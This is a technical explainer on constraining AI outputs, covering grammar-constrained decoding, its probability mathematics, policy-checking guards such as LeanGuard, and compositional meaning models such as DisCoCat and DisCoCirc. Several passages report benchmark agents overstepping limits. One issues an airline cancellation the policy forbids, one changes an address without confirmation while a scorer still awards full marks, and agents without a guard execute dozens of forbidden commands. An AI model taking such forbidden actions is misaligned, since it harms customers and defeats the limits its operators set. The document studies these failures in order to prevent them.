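# Constrained and Compositional Architectures as a Way to Specify AI Behaviour

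## What it means to specify a model's behaviour, and where structure can be imposed

Constrained and compositional architectures are designs for AI systems that let people check part of a system's behaviour from its structure. A designer may force every output to fit a grammar, combine the meanings of words by fixed rules that follow the structure of the sentence, or limit a neural network's internals to parts that a person can interpret. The usual alternative is to train a model without such restrictions and then test it. A formal restriction can guarantee that a property holds for every output, which testing cannot do. But the properties that formal rules can express are often narrower than the ones people want.

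### The refund request

Suppose a shop has connected a language model to its order system, and the model receives the instruction "refund this customer if the policy allows it". To issue the refund, the model has to generate a command that the order system can run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a return command with three arguments: an order number, a list of items, and a payment method for the refund. A short program can check that all three are present and in the right format, but it would pass the command whether or not the customer had a good claim. It would even pass a command with the order number and payment method swapped, because the interface declares both only as text.

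*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) traces a case in which a simulated airline passenger insists on cancelling a basic-economy booking for a refund. The policy allows a cancellation if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the ticket is business class, the passenger has travel insurance, or the airline itself cancelled a flight. None of these conditions is met, but the model generates the cancellation command anyway. The command itself is valid, since the reservation exists and belongs to the passenger, but the correct behaviour is to send nothing. A second program, placed between the model and the booking system, reads the cabin, booking date and insurance field from the stored record and blocks the command.

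*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an action is permitted from whether it is well-formed, because permission may depend on the database, earlier actions or what the customer has approved. Permission can also be checked formally if the policy is written as rules over records. For example, a program could then check whether a customer was entitled to a refund.

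How much of a policy can be enforced through structure depends on the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, compared the shop and the airline in a successor to τ-bench. In the shop, one status field ("pending" or "delivered") decides most questions of eligibility, and the tools enforce it. The airline's policy warns that the booking system does not check eligibility for cancellation or compensation, so only the model can enforce those rules. Cao also found 17 places in the two policies where the text does not determine a single right answer. For example, one clause offers compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" the booking, but it is unclear whether the passenger has to change or cancel first. The models mostly treated this as a requirement, the answer key did not, and on one task all twelve runs failed. No checker can resolve that ambiguity,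 so someone at the airline has to decide what the policy is.

### How a language model produces the command

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next one. A program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and repeats until it draws an end token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

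In ordinary sampling, every token has some probability above zero at every step, so a malformed refund command remains possible even if training makes it very rare. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a formal rule.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position up to and including it, and gives each of those positions a share proportional to exp(q·k / √d), where d is the number of entries in each of q and k. It then adds up the values, weighted by those shares.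 In the airline case, attention is how "basic economy", in a record early in the conversation, can influence a token the model generates much later. The second step is a small network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

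All these computations are governed by the network's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and that nobody writes or reads one by one. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can be drawn as an exact diagram of parts, but that these parts typically have no predefined meaning to a person. No place in the weights is marked as the cancellation policy. An opaque component is a learned part like this whose behaviour is not covered by any specification or proof.

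### Grammars, types and specifications

A formal grammar is a finite set of rules that generates exactly the strings that count as valid. A toy grammar for refunds might have three:

- a command is `refund(` followed by an order, a comma, an amount and `)`
- an order is `#` followed by four digits
- an amount is one or two digits, of which the first is not zero

These rules allow the string `refund(#4821,35)` but not `refund(35,#4821)`. A type is a label for what kind of thing an expression is and what it may be combined with. Types can express conditions that a simple grammar cannot track, such as that a variable on line 40 of a program holds a number because line 3 declared it as one. They could also rule out the swapped arguments in the shop's return command if the interface gave order numbers and payment methods their own types.

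Grammars and type systems are both specifications. A specification is a statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough to be checked. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes specification from verification, which is checking that a program meets its specification. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Programs for both readings compile. A specification can make clear which reading is meant, but only the user can judge whether the specification is right.

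Most documents that set out how a company's general-purpose model should behave are looser than this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes one such document, written in prose, as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI checks models against it with a suite of example scenarios, and concedes that no training process can cover every case and that explicit rules cannot capture everything that matters. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, moves further from explicit rules by reorganising the guidance around five values, so that models can use judgment in cases their instructions do not cover. "Refund if the policy allows it" falls somewhere between such a document and the toy grammar.

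### Testing, and guarantees by construction

Testing compares a system with its specification on finitely many inputs. It can miss a failure because the failing input was never tested, or because the scorer didn't check for that failure. The second problem occurred in the simulated shop, where the scorer compares the final state of the database with the expected one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports two runs that earned full marks although the model had changed a customer's address without first asking for the confirmation that the policy requires. Yao and colleagues had warned in 2024 that, for this reason, a full score might not be sufficient evidence of a successful run.

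A guarantee by construction is a property that every output has because of how the system is built. If a decoder blocks every token that would break the toy grammar, and returns only finished commands, then it never returns a malformed refund, whatever the customer types and whatever the model's weights are. This follows from the decoder's rules, so we can know it without testing the model.

Such a guarantee is only as good as the match between the target language and the set of outputs that the constrainer accepts. The target language is the set of all outputs that are valid under the intended rules, and the constrainer is the program that decides which tokens are allowed during constrained decoding. If the shop permits refunds in whole dollars from 1 to 100 and the toy grammar accepts the amounts 1 to 99, a constrainer built on that grammar is sound, because it accepts only outputs in the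 target language. It is not complete, because it rejects 100, which is also in the target language. If the grammar is changed to allow a third digit, the constrainer accepts 1 to 999, which makes it complete but no longer sound, because it now accepts amounts above 100.

A constrainer can be sound by blocking everything or complete by blocking nothing, but achieving both properties is hard for real programming languages. Biagiola and colleagues give the example of Java 25, which accepts old Java 8 programs and adds new features. A Java 25 constrainer is complete but unsound if the program must run on Java 8, and a Java 8 constrainer is sound but incomplete if the target is Java 25. They also describe a source of incompleteness that is harder to remove. Programs often call a function before defining it, and a constrainer that checks token by token cannot yet tell whether the definition will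 follow, so some constrainers forbid such calls.

The search for an output can add a limit of its own. *ChopChop* (2025) defines completeness for the whole decoding procedure: every valid string must have a non-zero chance of coming out. The decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) provably returns only strings that fit its grammar, but it explores a bounded number of continuations, so it can miss valid ones. (Readers who go on to Lahiri should know that the two words trade places there. Lahiri applies them to specifications, and a specification is "sound" if it rejects no correct program and "complete" if it rejects the incorrect ones.)

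### Three places for structure, and three questions

A designer can impose structure on the output, on the way meanings combine, or on the network's internals. A grammar or type system limits which strings the system can return, usually through token masking. Models such as DisCoCat and its successor DisCoCirc use a sentence's grammatical structure to combine learned word meanings into the meaning of the sentence. A functor, or structure-preserving map, links the grammar to the meanings. To keep the network's internals readable, the designer can, for example, build it only from the operations of a small programming language or allow it only a small number of connections.

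These methods differ so much that a claim of "guaranteed" behaviour means little on its own. For each method, it helps to ask which property it guarantees, over which inputs and outputs, and which opaque component remains.

LeanGuard, a system by Sankar and colleagues, checks each command that a model proposes against a policy written in Lean, a programming language that also supports computer-checked proofs. It allows a command only if at least one permission applies, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no needed data is missing or malformed. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every policy in their language and every history of events, each command LeanGuard allows satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy. This guarantee holds in the outside world only if the software that reports the state of the database does so faithfully and every command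 with consequences passes through the check. It does not cover what the model tells the customer. Both the model that proposes the commands and the step that turns a free-form conversation into a record of the customer's agreement remain opaque. In the experiments, another language model performed that step.

### Does structure add guarantees, or move the opacity?

On one view, structure provides guarantees that nothing else does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an ambitious version, in which a verifier shows, with a stated degree of assurance, that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to an explicit model of the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists a related programme of building systems from smaller verified components. On this view, the whole system need not be transparent, because a property that holds by construction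 permanently rules out one class of failure and leaves people with far less to review than the full network. For example, LeanGuard's three policies for simulated customer service contain 45 rules in 583 lines. Models executed at least 33 commands that those rules forbid when running without the guard, and none when running with it.

The rival view is that the opacity has only moved to the step where the company's prose becomes those 583 lines. In this case an AI authoring aid drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, and the proofs cannot catch a mistake made there. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The figure may not carry over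 to short business policies, but it does show that a translation can be formally valid and wrong. Readable structure has a similar weakness. Tull and colleagues, who favour models built from interpretable parts, acknowledge that a formal diagram does not itself give its parts a meaning, so any interpretation has to be added separately. A model may also take a reasoning shortcut, in which it satisfies every rule but its internal concepts don't mean what was intended.

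The first view is clearly right about the format of the refund command, because the grammar removes a class of errors without adding a new opaque part. It is harder to say which view is right about whether the refund was deserved. Code that anyone can read now checks the insurance field and the booking date, which is a real gain, but the code still relies on a language model to detect the customer's consent. In cases like this, the two views differ on whether the remaining opaque part is easier to check than the one the structure replaced.

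## What the mathematics of grammar-constrained decoding guarantees

A grammar can rule out malformed refund commands because of how the decoder uses it. For each new token, the decoder goes through five steps:

1. It parses the prefix, which is the text generated so far, to find its position in the grammar.
2. It computes the set of allowed tokens. A token belongs to this set if the prefix followed by that token is still the beginning of at least one valid string. The end token belongs to it only if the prefix is already a complete valid string.
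3. It masks all other tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero.
4. It renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
5. It samples a token from the result and appends it to the prefix.

In the toy refund grammar, an amount has one or two digits, so the token after the prefix `refund(#4821,3` must be another digit or the closing bracket. If the model gives probability 0.5 to `)`, 0.3 to `5` and 0.2 to `dollars`, the mask removes `dollars`, and renormalising raises the other two to 0.625 and 0.375.

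Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, proved that the set of allowed next tokens depends only on which strings the grammar accepts, not on how its rules are written. The rules do affect how much work it takes to compute that set. The paper compares two grammars that both accept every string of a's and b's. One needs a constant amount of work per token. The other has a rule that joins any two strings into a longer one, so for each token, a parser that tracks every possible reading must add a number of records that grows with the square of the length so far. An engineer can therefore replace a slow grammar with an equivalent fast one without changing the probability of any output.

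### Tokens that do not line up with grammar symbols

Step 2 is complicated because the model's token vocabulary is chosen without regard to the grammar, so a token need not match one grammar symbol. The order number `#4821` might consist of the tokens `#48` and `21`, and a single token such as `1,3` could end the order number and begin the amount. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a language for formulas about binary numbers. The model is partway through `(bvand s t)` and has so far generated `(`, `b` and `v`. The parser, which works with whole symbols, has not advanced since the opening bracket. The lexer, which assembles characters into symbols, has already narrowed the next symbol to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`.

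A constrainer therefore has to check tokens against both the lexer and the parser. Doing this from scratch for the whole vocabulary at each step would be slow, so many tools compute part of the answer in advance. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D’Antoni, 2025) made this preparation 17.71 times faster than existing approaches. A constrainer could avoid the problem by allowing only tokens that match whole symbols. It would still be sound, but it would block `#48` and push the model to split text in ways it rarely does.

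### Why every finished output is grammatical

Every output that finishes with the end token is grammatical, which can be proved by induction. The empty prefix is the beginning of some valid string, as long as the grammar accepts at least one. Each step appends only a token that keeps the prefix the beginning of some valid string. The decoder can generate the end token only when the prefix is a complete valid string.

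This argument doesn't depend on the model's weights or the prompt, so it holds for any weights and any prompt. It does require step 2 to be implemented correctly, because a bug there could let through a token that breaks the grammar.

### Outputs that run out of tokens

The proof covers only outputs that reach the end token, but real systems stop after a fixed number of tokens. The toy refund grammar is safe because its longest string has 16 characters, which need at most 17 tokens, including the end token. JSON, a common notation for nested records, has no maximum length, so a decoder can keep opening braces that the grammar allows until it reaches the token limit.

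Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, measured the effect on function calls with a limit of 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, about 95% of the JSON calls satisfied the constraint. When they changed step 2 to allow a token only if a valid string could still be completed within the limit, the share rose to 100%. Their constraints are finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and so cannot track unlimited nesting. A program can work backwards from an automaton's final states to find which states can finish in one token, in two tokens and so on. The stricter mask barely increased the running time.

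Unlimited nesting is harder because it requires a context-free grammar, whose parser needs a stack to track open brackets. The stack can grow without limit, so no table can list every state. The distance-guided decoder in *Stay Within Your Bounds* (August 2026) sets a maximum stack height and precomputes, for each parser state below that height, an upper bound on the number of tokens needed to finish. During generation, it drops any continuation whose bound exceeds the number of tokens left.

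Suppose that a valid string is a run of balanced brackets followed by `x`, and that the budget is three tokens. After `(`, two tokens remain. A second `(` would leave one token for the three characters `))x`, so the decoder rules it out, takes `)` and finishes with `()x`. Ordinary masking would allow `(((`, which uses the whole budget without completing a valid string. *Stay Within Your Bounds* proves that the decoder always returns a valid output if the bound computed for the empty prefix fits the budget. Otherwise, the decoder reports that it cannot certify a completion.

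In tests on JSON with three models and 120 tokens, all of this decoder's outputs were valid, compared with 88% to 96% for four widely used masking tools. Preparing the grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, took 3 hours and 40 minutes, but it only has to be done once.

The same tests show a second kind of failure. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, the tool SynCode always produced JSON that parsed for one of the models, but 17% of the outputs did not match the required schema, which lists the fields and their types. Running out of tokens cannot explain these mismatches, because a cut-off record does not parse. If SynCode worked correctly, the grammar it enforced must have been looser than the schema, making SynCode an unsound constrainer for that target language. The paper instead attributes such failures to a lack of lookahead.

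### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking can also change which valid outputs are likely. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) prompted Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, to generate a binary string that ends with a 1. Without constraints, it did so about 90% of the time. When they imposed the grammar 00000 | 1(0|1)^4, which accepts the string 00000 and every five-digit string that begins with 1, the share of outputs ending with a 1 fell to 30%.

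The model gave 0 and 1 about the same probability as a first token, and the grammar allows both. But the only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000, so after a 0 the mask forces four more zeros, however improbable they are.

A uniform model makes the arithmetic simple. It generates five digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so all 32 strings are equally likely, and 17 of them are grammatical. A decoder that removes the invalid strings and keeps the model's relative probabilities should return each valid string with probability 1/17. Under masking, the first token is 0 half of the time, and every such output becomes 00000. The other 16 valid strings each have probability 1/32.

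| | Unconstrained model | Faithful to the model | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string that begins with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |

Masking makes 00000 eight and a half times as likely as it should be. In the faithful distribution, each valid string has its original probability divided by the total probability of all valid strings. Park and colleagues call sampling from this distribution grammar-aligned decoding.

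The distortion can occur even when each branch contains the same number of valid strings. Alpay and Senturk give an example with only two valid strings, `a` and `ba`. The model starts with `a` 60% of the time and with `b` 40% of the time. After `a` it stops with probability 0.1, and after `b` it continues with `a` with probability 0.01 and then stops. The faithful probability of `ba` is 0.004 / (0.06 + 0.004), or about 6%, but masking returns it 40% of the time.

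### The exact correction

The missing quantity is the chance that the model, left unconstrained, would finish validly from a given prefix. Call it h(prefix). The faithful probability of the next token v is then

q(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix) · h(prefix v) / h(prefix)

where p is the model's own probability and "prefix v" is the prefix with v appended. This is Bayes' rule: it gives the probability of v on the condition that the output turns out valid. Mathematicians know the construction as a Doob h-transform.

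In the uniform example, a prefix of 0 must be followed by four more zeros, so h(0) = (1/2)^4 = 1/16. Every continuation of 1 is valid, so h(1) = 1. For the empty prefix, h = 1/2 · 1/16 + 1/2 · 1 = 17/32. The first token should therefore be 0 with probability (1/2 · 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17, which is the faithful value. Each later zero then has probability 1. For example, h(00) = 1/8, so the second zero has probability (1/2 · 1/8) / (1/16) = 1.

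Masking amounts to using the same formula with h set to 1 for every allowed token and 0 for every blocked one. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gives the right next-token probabilities only if the true value of h is the same for all allowed tokens.

They also measured how far masking can be from the faithful distribution, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It ranges from 0 to 1, and in the uniform example it is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44. When Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, generated balanced brackets of up to 16 characters, the distance was 0.996. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, it was between 0.174 and 0.681.

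These figures come from cases where the model rarely produces a valid string on its own. In the bracket test, h of the empty prefix was about one in ten million. The distortion must be small when h(empty) is close to 1. Renormalising never lowers the probability of an allowed token, so masking gives every valid string at least its original probability. The total variation distance from the faithful distribution is therefore at most 1 − h(empty). If a model would produce valid output 99% of the time without a mask, masking can shift at most 1% of the probability. The problem should therefore matter most for weak models, unusual formats and prompts that do not describe the format. When h(empty) is one in ten million, it is doubtful whether the faithful distribution is worth recovering, since it reflects only what the model does in extremely rare cases.

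### Why h is hard to compute, and what can replace it

Computing h exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, whose number usually grows exponentially with length. The grammar alone can make this hard. With a uniform model, h is the number of valid strings divided by the number of all strings, and Nie and colleagues proved that computing it for general context-free grammars is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The network also makes it hard because, as Park and colleagues point out, the probability of the last token depends on every token before it, so a program cannot reuse the work for one continuation on another.

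The simplest exact sampling method is to generate without constraints and discard invalid outputs. This takes 1/h(empty) attempts on average, which is about 1.9 in the uniform example and ten million for Qwen3-8B's brackets.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, uses earlier outputs to correct its estimates of h. It begins as ordinary masking, with every estimate set to 1. After each output, it goes back along the path and subtracts the probability of the tokens that the mask blocked. In the uniform example, a single output of 00000 corrects the estimate of h(0) to 1/16, and from then on the first token is 0 with probability 1/17. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as outputs accumulate.

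But convergence can be very slow. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can correct for it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. Özgü and colleagues found that ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output on a full SQL grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead revises an output repeatedly, so that the output's distribution approaches the faithful one.

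Dang and colleagues build on sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several outputs in parallel. At each step it multiplies each output's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place, then copies or drops outputs according to their weights. In the uniform example, the half of the outputs that start with 0 end up with weight 1/16 while the others keep weight 1, which restores the probability of starting with 0 to 1/17. To need fewer parallel outputs, they estimate h with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model trained to imitate the language model. With 16 parallel outputs, accuracy on function calls rose from 69.7% to 71.6%, but generation took about ten times as long as without constraints. On SQL with eight parallel outputs, ordinary masks reached 67.2%, the budget-aware mask alone 69.0%, and the version with the estimate of h 69.1%, so nearly all of the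 gain came from the stricter mask.

Özgü and colleagues estimate h from information the constrainer already has. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs, record the parser state, lexer state and next token at every step, and label each step by whether the finished output parsed. They train a small statistical model to predict this label, and the decoder corrects each allowed token's probability by multiplying it by the prediction. The guarantee about form still holds because blocked tokens stay blocked.

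On 14 grammars for binary-number formulas, the simpler version of this model matched or beat masking on 12. Averaged over the grammars, its KL divergence from the faithful distribution was four to five times smaller than masking's. Generating an output took 2.52 seconds, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. Results on SQL were mixed, with masking remaining closest to the faithful distribution on one of four queries. The method also needs successful outputs to learn from, and if h were one in ten million, 1,000 outputs would almost certainly contain none.

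If a format has few enough valid strings, a program can list them all and compute h exactly. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings and reduced the distance for Qwen3-8B to zero, up to rounding. They also tried an approximation that takes less compute because it looks only one token ahead. It reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359 in a toy model of brackets, but raised it from 0.575 to 0.622 on one JSON format. Their error bound helps to explain why approximation is difficult. If every estimate of h is within δ of the true value and the average of h over the allowed tokens is m, the error in the next-token distribution is at most δ / (m − δ). When δ is 0.05, the bound is about 0.11 if m is 0.5, but 5 if m is 0.06, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

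Exact sampling is also possible for diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once over several rounds. Within a round, they predict each position independently, which removes the long-range dependence that makes h intractable. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) samples the automaton's state in the middle of the text, then in the middle of each half, and so on down to single tokens. The paper proves that the result exactly follows the model's predictions in that round, conditioned on the constraint.

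*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) changes the model itself through training. In its example of the problem, a model gives most of its probability to "great" and "huge", but the grammar accepts neither. The model therefore takes the allowed word "real" and ends up with "real disaster", although the right answer was "major success". The method generates several valid outputs for each input and rewards those to which the original model assigns high probability and from which it could reconstruct the input.

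On three tasks, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the trained models beat masked decoding without training by 9.8 points on average, using the same compute per output. The largest gain was 22.8 points, in translating English into written sign-language glosses. For finding names in text, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.857 with beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, while the trained model scored 0.787. The training optimises a reward, and there is no proof that the outputs follow the faithful distribution. A new grammar requires a new round of training.

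### Valid commands that are still wrong

The toy refund grammar accepts 990,000 commands, and at most one of them is right for a given customer. Richer rules, such as type constraints, can shrink the set, but a valid output can still be false or unwanted. In the SQL tests from *Stay Within Your Bounds*, every query was grammatical, but only 51.5% to 62.8% returned the right result, depending on the model.

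Even if the probabilities were corrected exactly, the output might not reflect what the model would have done without the grammar. In the airline case, the right response was to send no command. Suppose a model would refuse in ordinary prose 97% of the time, generate a cancellation 2% of the time and generate the command `no_action` 1% of the time. If the grammar accepts only cancellations, every finished output is a cancellation. If it also accepts `no_action`, two-thirds of outputs under the faithful distribution are still cancellations, because the prose refusals are discarded rather than counted as `no_action`. A developer can explain `no_action` in the prompt to make the model use it more often, but how well that works depends on the model's weights, which neither the proof about form nor the formula for h covers.

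## What grammar-based models of meaning guarantee

A constrainer uses a grammar to restrict which strings a model may return. Other systems use grammar to work out what a sentence means. Coecke, Sadrzadeh and Clark proposed the best-known design of this kind, DisCoCat (categorical compositional distributional semantics), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010). It combines two older approaches.

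In the distributional approach, the meaning of a word is a vector that records how often other words occur near it. If "dog" occurs six times near "eat", five times near "sleep" and seven times near "run", its vector is (6, 5, 7). Words with similar uses get similar vectors, but the approach has no rule for combining them into the meaning of a sentence. The symbolic approach has such rules, but traditionally they yield only true or false, not degrees of similarity. DisCoCat represents words as vectors and uses the grammar of a sentence to combine them into its meaning.

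### Types that cancel

The grammar is a pregroup, a system devised by the mathematician Joachim Lambek in which every word has a type and neighbouring types can cancel. The basic types include n for a noun and s for a sentence. Every type p also has a left adjoint p^l and a right adjoint p^r, which obey two rules:

p^l p → 1 and p p^r → 1

Here 1 is the empty type, which makes no difference when it stands next to another. (The full definition also allows the expansions 1 → p p^l and 1 → p^r p, but nobody needs them to check a sentence.) A transitive verb such as "likes" has the type n^r s n^l, meaning that it becomes a sentence once it has a noun on its left and another on its right. "Alice likes Bob" therefore reduces as follows:

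n (n^r s n^l) n → s n^l n → s

A string of words is a sentence if its types reduce to s. "Likes Alice Bob" has the types (n^r s n^l) n n, which reduce to n^r s n and no further, because n^r cancels only with a noun on its left.

A functor then turns the reduction into a calculation. It preserves structure in the sense that translating two steps of the reduction and then joining them gives the same result as joining them and then translating. In DisCoCat, the functor sends n to a vector space N and s to a vector space S. It sends neighbouring types to the tensor product of their spaces, whose elements are tables of numbers with one index for each space. The verb is therefore a table with three indices, one for the subject, one for the sentence and one for the object. Each cancellation becomes a contraction, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. Entry k of the sentence's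 meaning is

Σ_i Σ_j Alice_i · likes_ikj · Bob_j

Tull and colleagues describe DisCoCat as a functor in this way. The 2010 paper gets the same calculation by pairing each vector space with a grammatical type. It keeps the types because vector spaces alone do not record word order. N ⊗ S and S ⊗ N are mathematically interchangeable.

### A worked example

Suppose that N has two dimensions and S has one, so the meaning of a sentence is a single score for how far it holds. Let Alice be (1, 0) and Bob be (0, 1). The verb is then a matrix, with the person who likes in the rows and the person liked in the columns:

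| likes | first object entry | second object entry |
|---|---|---|
| first subject entry | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| second subject entry | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In "Alice likes Bob", Alice's vector selects the first row and Bob's the second column, so the score is 0.9. In "Bob likes Alice", Bob's vector selects the second row and Alice's the first column, so the score is 0.1. A model that only added the word vectors would give both sentences the same meaning.

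The same matrix can score sentences about people with no recorded likes. If Carol is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between Alice and Bob, then "Carol likes Bob" scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

The grammar determines how this calculation combines the words, so the subject is always contracted with the first index of the verb and the object with the last. It guarantees that every sentence of the grammar has a meaning in the same space S, so any two sentences can be compared, and that two words with the same type and the same vector are interchangeable in every sentence. But it does not guarantee that word order matters, because "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" would get the same score if the matrix for "likes" were symmetric.

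The grammar doesn't determine that the entry is 0.9. In the 2010 paper's simplest example, each person has their own axis, and the verb's entry is 1 if the first person likes the second and 0 otherwise. Coecke and colleagues assumed that in practice the entries would come from data, and they left the method to later work. In *A Compositional Distributional Semantics, Two Concrete Constructions, and some Experimental Evaluations*, Sadrzadeh and Grefenstette (2011) gave concrete constructions and tested them on text from the British National Corpus. If nouns and sentences each have 300 dimensions, one transitive verb has 27 million entries, and the theory doesn't define what any of them stands for.

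The meanings of some function words can be set by hand instead of learned from text. Coecke and colleagues do this for "not" by giving the sentence space S two axes, one for true and one for false, and having "not" swap them. "John does not like Mary" is then the swapped version of "John likes Mary" whatever the table for "like" contains, and swapping twice always restores the original. The construction guarantees this, but whether the swap captures negation depends on what the axes represent. In another of their examples, the axes stand for love and hate, and "likes" is three-quarters "loves" and one-quarter "hates". "Does not like" then becomes one-quarter "loves" and three-quarters "hates", so the model cannot represent John being indifferent to Mary. If S were learned from text, its axes might not stand for opposites, in which case swapping them would not be negation, even though swapping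 twice would still restore the original.

### Sentences as processes

DisCoCat turns a sentence into a vector, so it keeps no separate record of each person or thing that could be updated in the next sentence. Its successor, DisCoCirc, gives each person or thing in a text a wire, which carries its state from sentence to sentence. Words are boxes that change these states. An adjective or intransitive verb acts on one wire, and a transitive verb acts on two. An adverb is a box with a hole that another box fills. For example, "clumsily" takes in the box for "dance" and returns a new box. The boxes can be small neural networks or circuits on a quantum computer.

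Tull and colleagues give the example text "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire" and the question "Is Bob employed?" The box for "hired" takes the starting states of Alice and Bob and returns updated ones. The box for "spoke to" takes Alice's new state and Claire's starting state. The question connects only to Bob's wire. No path leads from Claire's wire to the question, so her state cannot affect the answer, whatever functions training produces for the boxes. Anyone can check this from the diagram without inspecting the weights. A fully connected network has no such guarantee, because every input has a path to every output.

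Grammar-based models can guarantee some properties that people want. For example, a shop might require that a customer's name never affects a refund. In DisCoCirc, a given verb acts in the same way on any pair of wires, whatever their labels. If all wires also start in the same state, changing a name throughout the text cannot change the decision.

The missing path can also guarantee a mistake. Suppose the text is "Alice's firm hired Bob. The firm then went bankrupt." The second sentence adds a box to the firm's wire but not to Bob's, so the bankruptcy provably cannot affect the model's answer about Bob's job. Tull and colleagues restrict their example to facts in chronological order, and warn that this behaviour may be unsuitable for other kinds of text.

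### Compositional models and interpretable ones

Tull and colleagues generalise this approach to all kinds of AI models. They define a compositional model as having three parts: a set of wires and boxes for drawing diagrams; a kind of computation, such as functions on vectors or quantum processes; and a functor from the diagrams to the computations. The boxes are the model's generators, the basic parts it is built from.

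An ordinary neural network meets this definition. Each neuron computes σ(w_1x_1 + … + w_nx_n + b), where the x's are its inputs, the w's and b are learned numbers, and σ is a fixed function. Its diagram has a box for each multiplication, one for the sum and one for σ. Joining the neurons' diagrams gives a diagram of the whole network, and composing the functions in the boxes gives exactly the function the network computes. In this weak sense, the behaviour of any network follows from its parts and their arrangement, but people can usually interpret only the inputs and outputs.

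A model is compositionally interpretable only if its generators and wires have meanings that people understand. Tull and colleagues distinguish two levels of interpretation. An abstract interpretation gives the meaning of a part, for example that a wire represents brightness. A concrete interpretation also gives the meaning of its values, for example that 0 is dark and 1 is bright. In DisCoCat, every word's table has an abstract interpretation because it stands for that word. It usually has no concrete interpretation, because nobody can say what, for example, entry (17, 4, 203) in the table for "likes" means.

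Tull and colleagues' example of a model with a complete concrete interpretation is a short list of rules discussed by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. The list predicts that a released prisoner will be arrested within two years if the prisoner is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Each box in its diagram is a condition that anyone can read. Rudin claims that the list performs as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system for the same task. Models of language have no comparably short list of readable conditions, so the question for DisCoCirc is how much one can prove with only the abstract interpretation.

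### Proofs by rewriting

One answer is to prove things about a diagram by replacing pieces of it with equal pieces. Consider a text that puts Bob in the kitchen and Claire in the garden, then reports that Alice follows Bob and asks where she is. Suppose that the boxes obey two equations:

- After "X follows Y", X is where Y is.
- After "X is in Y", the answer to "Where is X?" is Y.

The first equation turns the question about Alice into a question about Bob, and the second gives the answer, "the kitchen". The proof works for any names and places, and for chains of followers of any length, so it covers texts that nobody has tested. Tull and colleagues call such an argument a rewrite explanation, provided that every part of its diagrams has a meaning people understand.

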